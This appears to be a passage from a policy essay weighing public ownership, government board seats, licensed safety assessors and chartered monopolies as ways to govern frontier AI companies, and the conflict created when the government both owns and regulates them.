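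Supporters of public ownership also want the public to have a say in decisions that are important but not catastrophic. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) ask whether people will have any influence over how a handful of AI companies change work and public debate. They note that many other countries own parts of major companies, including Renault and Volkswagen. A safety regulator would have no authority to object if a developer designed its products to replace as many workers as possible, but a director might.

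This argument supports public ownership in general better than it supports board seats filled by the President. People who voted against the President would have no particular voice through his appointees. Wilkins and Tucker themselves complain that there was little or no public debate when the Trump administration began buying into companies. If Congress wants to discourage some kinds of automation or surveillance, it can debate a law that applies to every company.

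### The case for regulation without ownership

Regulation can cover all developers at once. The FRONTIER Act would make the largest ones hire independent assessors licensed by the Commerce Department. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an article in the partisan newsletter amuse on X, says this group would include only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The assessors would judge whether a company's safety plan was good enough, including for models it used internally. A separate House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to maintain a way to shut down their advanced systems.

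A regulator can also hire specialists and compare companies, while a government director at one company sees only that company. Common Dreams reported that Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed Jayapal's framework and pointed out that the government already sets terms for banks, drug makers and nuclear operators. The government does not need board seats to impose those terms.

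Critics reply that companies may capture the people who check them. Truthout reported that AI laboratories might pay the evaluators' salaries under Anthropic's bill. Representative Josh Gottheimer thinks private audits are not enough for the most advanced models and wants mandatory government review. The newsletter warns instead that there will be too few licensed assessors and that waiting for one will hurt new companies. But it also reports that only very large developers would need licensed assessors and that GAO would study the market for them every year. Gottheimer's criticism is more serious, because an assessor that depends on a few huge customers has good reason to keep them happy.

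A harder objection is that regulation would not keep a President away from the companies either, since he already has influence without any board seats. In 2026 the administration banned Anthropic from Pentagon contracts and later forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. A source told CNN that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. In November Nvidia's board reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, 11 days after he resigned, and Lau and colleagues report that Trump had lobbied the board directly.

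Some of those actions may have been justified, but they show how much a President can do from outside the company. A new regulator would give him another tool, particularly if he could dismiss its head. But a statute can make officials give written reasons, treat similar companies alike, and defend their orders in court, while a director who votes no in a private meeting may not have to explain himself to anyone outside the company. The law has to include those protections, though, and the FRONTIER Act would limit how far courts could review its first emergency orders.

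On balance, regulation is better than a charter for keeping the government informed and stopping dangerous work. A charter's one real advantage is early access to the company's plans, which Congress can require of a regulated company too. Neither approach reliably protects against a President who wants to misuse it, but regulation is easier to challenge openly.

### Would a chartered developer need a monopoly?

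A veto at one company would do little good if its rivals could train the same model. Customers and engineers would move to the rivals that trained it. Congress would therefore have to apply the veto to every developer or give the chartered company a monopoly.

An important attraction of a monopoly is that the chartered company could delay a release without worrying that a U.S. competitor would overtake it. Another argument is that training frontier models is a natural monopoly, since a single company would not duplicate the cost of training similar models.

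But several companies have already found investors willing to pay for the duplication, which private satellite companies had not done in 1962. Their models also differ, so customers can switch if one is expensive or unreliable, and researchers can learn about one company's mistakes by comparing its models with another's. A monopoly would remove these checks. It would also give a President a single company to pressure, and the government might feel unable to let that company fail, as happened with USEC.

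The monopoly might not last either. INTELSAT lost much of its telephone business to fiber-optic cables that its rules did not cover. A cheaper way of training models, or a developer in another country, could take business from a chartered AI company in the same way. Congress would then have accepted the drawbacks of a monopoly and lost the ability to slow AI development safely.

Chartering every developer would avoid creating a monopoly, but it would be a more awkward way to regulate them than using a single regulator. Five companies with three government directors each would need fifteen directors, who might apply five different standards. If the same three people sat on every board, they would know the secrets of all five competitors.

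Jayapal avoids these problems by giving safety decisions to federal officials instead of the reserved directors. But her plan would make Congress vote on each large AI company, which would invite the companies to lobby every member and would let a hostile majority punish a company for its politics. The national banks she uses as a model get their charters from a federal regulator, not from Congress.

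### Can the government be both owner and regulator?

The federal government already owns stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count reported by CBS News. Tad DeHaven, a Cato analyst, compared the government to a referee with "a personal stake in the teams". A government that owned part of OpenAI but not of Anthropic might be slower to punish OpenAI, or quicker to give it contracts.

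Sanders's plan partly answers this objection, because the fund would own half of every large developer and so would have less reason to favor any one of them. It would still have a reason to favor the industry over everyone else. If a safety pause cut the value of the $7 trillion fund by 10 percent, the yearly payment would fall by about $100 per person. Voters would notice that loss immediately but would not see an accident the pause had prevented.

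Under the plan, a company would also lose half its stock once its yearly AI sales reached $200 million, while one with $199 million would keep all of it. Some companies would stop growing or move abroad to avoid this. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which Sanders admires, owns no more than 10 percent of any listed company, according to TAG24.

Sanders says the public cannot lose money even if AI companies collapse, because it would pay nothing for the shares. That is true of the original transfer, but people who had come to depend on the payments would press the government to rescue the companies. The Decoder expects critics to raise the same objection to OpenAI's much smaller offer.

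Congress can reduce the conflict by separating the owner from the regulator and limiting the size of the stake. It cannot eliminate the conflict, because the government already takes 21 percent of corporate profits in tax. Once a company was paying the full rate, a nonvoting 5 percent stake would raise the public's share of each dollar of profit from 21 cents to about 25 cents. A 50 percent stake would raise it to about 60 cents, and the government would then lose more than the private shareholders whenever it told a company to stop.
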